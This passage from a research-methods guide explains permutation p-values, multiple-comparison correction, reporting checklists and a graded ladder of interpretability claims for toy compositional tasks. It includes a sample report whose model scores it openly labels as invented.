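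The last row uses a formula that Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend for random permutations:

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

Here m is the number of random labellings and b is the number that score at least as high as the real one. Many researchers use b/m instead, which gives an impossible p-value of zero when the real labelling outscores every random one. With 20 labellings and a threshold of 5%, this mistake raises the false positive rate to 2/21, or 9.5%. The experimenter also has to choose the real run in advance, since the best of five real runs has an unfair advantage over single runs on each of the 20 random labellings.

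Eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive. Holm's correction requires the smallest of the eight p-values to be at most 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Comparing five runs with five can produce a p-value that small, but 20 random labellings can't, and at least 159 are needed. The correction should cover all the comparisons the experimenter made, not just the ones in the report, as in the Python library that *evalci* (2026) describes. It is simpler to name one main comparison before training and present the others without p-values.

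A non-significant result from a few seeds is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) estimates that, in one noisy setting, a test would detect a 1.5-fold difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten, and 84% with fifteen.

A low p-value, for its part, doesn't rule out the shortcuts that also beat the random-label control, such as swapping.

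### Which checklist items apply

Several conferences require authors to fill in a reporting checklist, and NeurIPS rejects papers without one. The NeurIPS checklist's items on code, data splits, training settings and limitations all apply to toy tasks. Authors have to say which source of variation their error bars capture, such as the starting weights or the split. They should also disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs, which hints at what the paper leaves out. Authors can answer "no" to an item if they explain why. None of the 16 items covers the shortcuts that could have produced a result, so a paper can satisfy the whole list and still make the mistakes described in earlier sections.

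The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a computational linguistics conference, includes two items that are especially useful here: the exact number of training runs and the criterion for choosing among them. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions in the same field, includes a checklist in its submission form. *REFORMS* (2024), a checklist for other sciences that use machine learning, has 32 questions that 19 researchers agreed on.

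Authors can also publish a failed check as a standalone result. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines have a category for negative results, but the result must be surprising and authors must analyse it in depth. A paper reporting only that a model scored 5% on isolated facts would not qualify, but one that also showed that a model with shared weights succeeds on the same data would have a better chance.

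### A sample report

This example uses the version of the task with five surface forms. The model scores and other results are invented, except for the shortcut scores, which come from earlier sections.

> We created 20 items and 10 operations, each with five forms, and drew the ten permutations once. We held out the 20 pairs whose second operation comes three or four places after the first. Form e of every item and operation appears in the atomic facts but not in the composed training queries. We trained five four-layer transformers on real labels and five on random labels, using a new random permutation for every pair of operations in each random-label run. The seed controls the starting weights and the order of the training data. We trained all ten models for 200,000 steps, long after they had fitted their training data. Before training, we chose accuracy on held-out pairs in familiar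 forms as our main measure. For the partial-input tests, we trained new models on shortened queries and tested them on the held-out pairs. For the isolated-fact tests, we trained five more models with four isolated facts per operation and tested them on queries from the held-out pairs. Our code, permutations and splits are public.

| Test (accuracy in %, model scores invented) | Shortcut scores | Real labels, seeds 1–5 | Random labels, seeds 1–5 |
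|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts in training | Memorising: 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Composed queries in training | Memorising: 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Trained queries with a withheld form | Memorising and knowing synonyms: 100 | 97, 96, 98, 95, 94 | 96, 94, 97, 95, 95 |
| Held-out pairs, familiar forms | Elimination: 5; ignoring the last operation: 22; swapping: 100 | 93.1, 90.4, 95.2, 88.3, 5.0 | 4.6, 5.5, 4.9, 5.2, 4.8 |
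| Held-out pairs with a withheld form | As above | 85, 80, 89, 76, 5 | 5, 6, 4, 5, 5 |
| Starting item hidden | At most 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| First operation hidden | At most about 22 | 6, 5, 7, 5, 6 | 5, 4, 5, 6, 5 |
| Last operation hidden | At most about 22 | 14, 13, 15, 14, 12 | 5, 5, 6, 4, 5 |
| Isolated fact as first step only | Swapping plus elimination: 25 | 71, 64, 75, 58, 6 | Not run |
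| Isolated fact as second step only | Swapping plus elimination: 25 | 5, 6, 3, 5, 5 | Not run |

Four of the five real-label models did well on held-out pairs. The fifth fitted its training data but scored 5.0% on those pairs. We found no fault in that run and kept it in the analysis. An exact one-sided test of all five against the random-label models gives p = 3/252, or 0.012. In the weakest of the four successful runs, the standard deviation across the 20 pairs was 15 points, which gives a 95% interval of 81% to 95%. Our activation-patching test for the bridge value failed because control patches that carried the same bridge value changed the answer in 38% of cases, when they should have left it alone. We dropped the random-label version of the isolated-fact test because we ran out of compute. We conclude that, for these permutations, training usually produces a model that can answer queries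 from pairs of operations it has never seen together, even in unfamiliar forms. Swapping could explain this result. Most of the models in the isolated-fact test could also use a separately learned fact as the first step, which swapping cannot explain, but none could use one as the second step. We make no claim about whether any of the models uses the bridge value.

The p-value is 3/252 instead of 1/252 because of the failed run. Swapping its score of 5.0% with the random-label score of 5.2% or 5.5% would widen the difference between the groups, so three arrangements, counting the real one, are at least this extreme. Leaving out the failed run would raise the average on held-out pairs from 74% to 92% and hide that the same training can produce a model that only memorises.

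The row for trained queries with a withheld form is also worth keeping, because readers can see from the equally high random-label scores that it shouldn't count as evidence of composition.

### A ladder of claims

The sample report concludes only what its evidence supports. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability papers often claim more than that. They distinguish observing that two things go together, changing one to see whether the other changes, and claiming what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence of one kind does not justify a claim of the next. For toy tasks, an ordered list that also includes test scores is more useful.

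| Claim | Evidence required | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits the training data | Full accuracy on atomic facts and on composed queries, scored separately | A memorised list |
| It answers new queries from trained pairs | Accuracy on held-out starting items well above what elimination and partial inputs allow | Swapping |
| It answers queries from new pairs | Accuracy on whole held-out pairs well above the partial-input baselines and the random-label control, with every seed reported | Swapping |
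| It does so for concepts, not just particular tokens | Similar accuracy on held-out pairs with withheld forms | Swapping between synonyms as well as beginnings |
| It combines separately learned facts | Success with isolated facts in both steps, on held-out pairs | Combining the two operations into one table first |
| It represents the intermediate value | A simple probe reads M at the last token before H appears, and does much worse on random labels and on an untrained model | The model may not use M |
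| It computes the intermediate step and uses it | Success on new pairs, patches that produce the predicted new answer, and control patches that leave the answer alone | A different method on queries the experimenter did not patch |

The sample report supports the first four claims and part of the fifth. The claims are only roughly in order, because a model can satisfy a later one and fail an earlier one. For instance, a random-label model represents M but can't answer queries from new pairs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about its own six levels of claims, which range from the claim that some decoder can read the information to the claim that the information affects behaviour.

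*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns against confusing the last two kinds of claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends controls with randomised weights or shuffled labels for every method of looking inside a model, not just probes.

Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention, such as a successful patch, shows that changing an activation changes the output under the tested conditions, but not that the experimenter has found the model's only mechanism. In the running example, the report should therefore list the patched queries and give the share that produced exactly the predicted answer for each seed.
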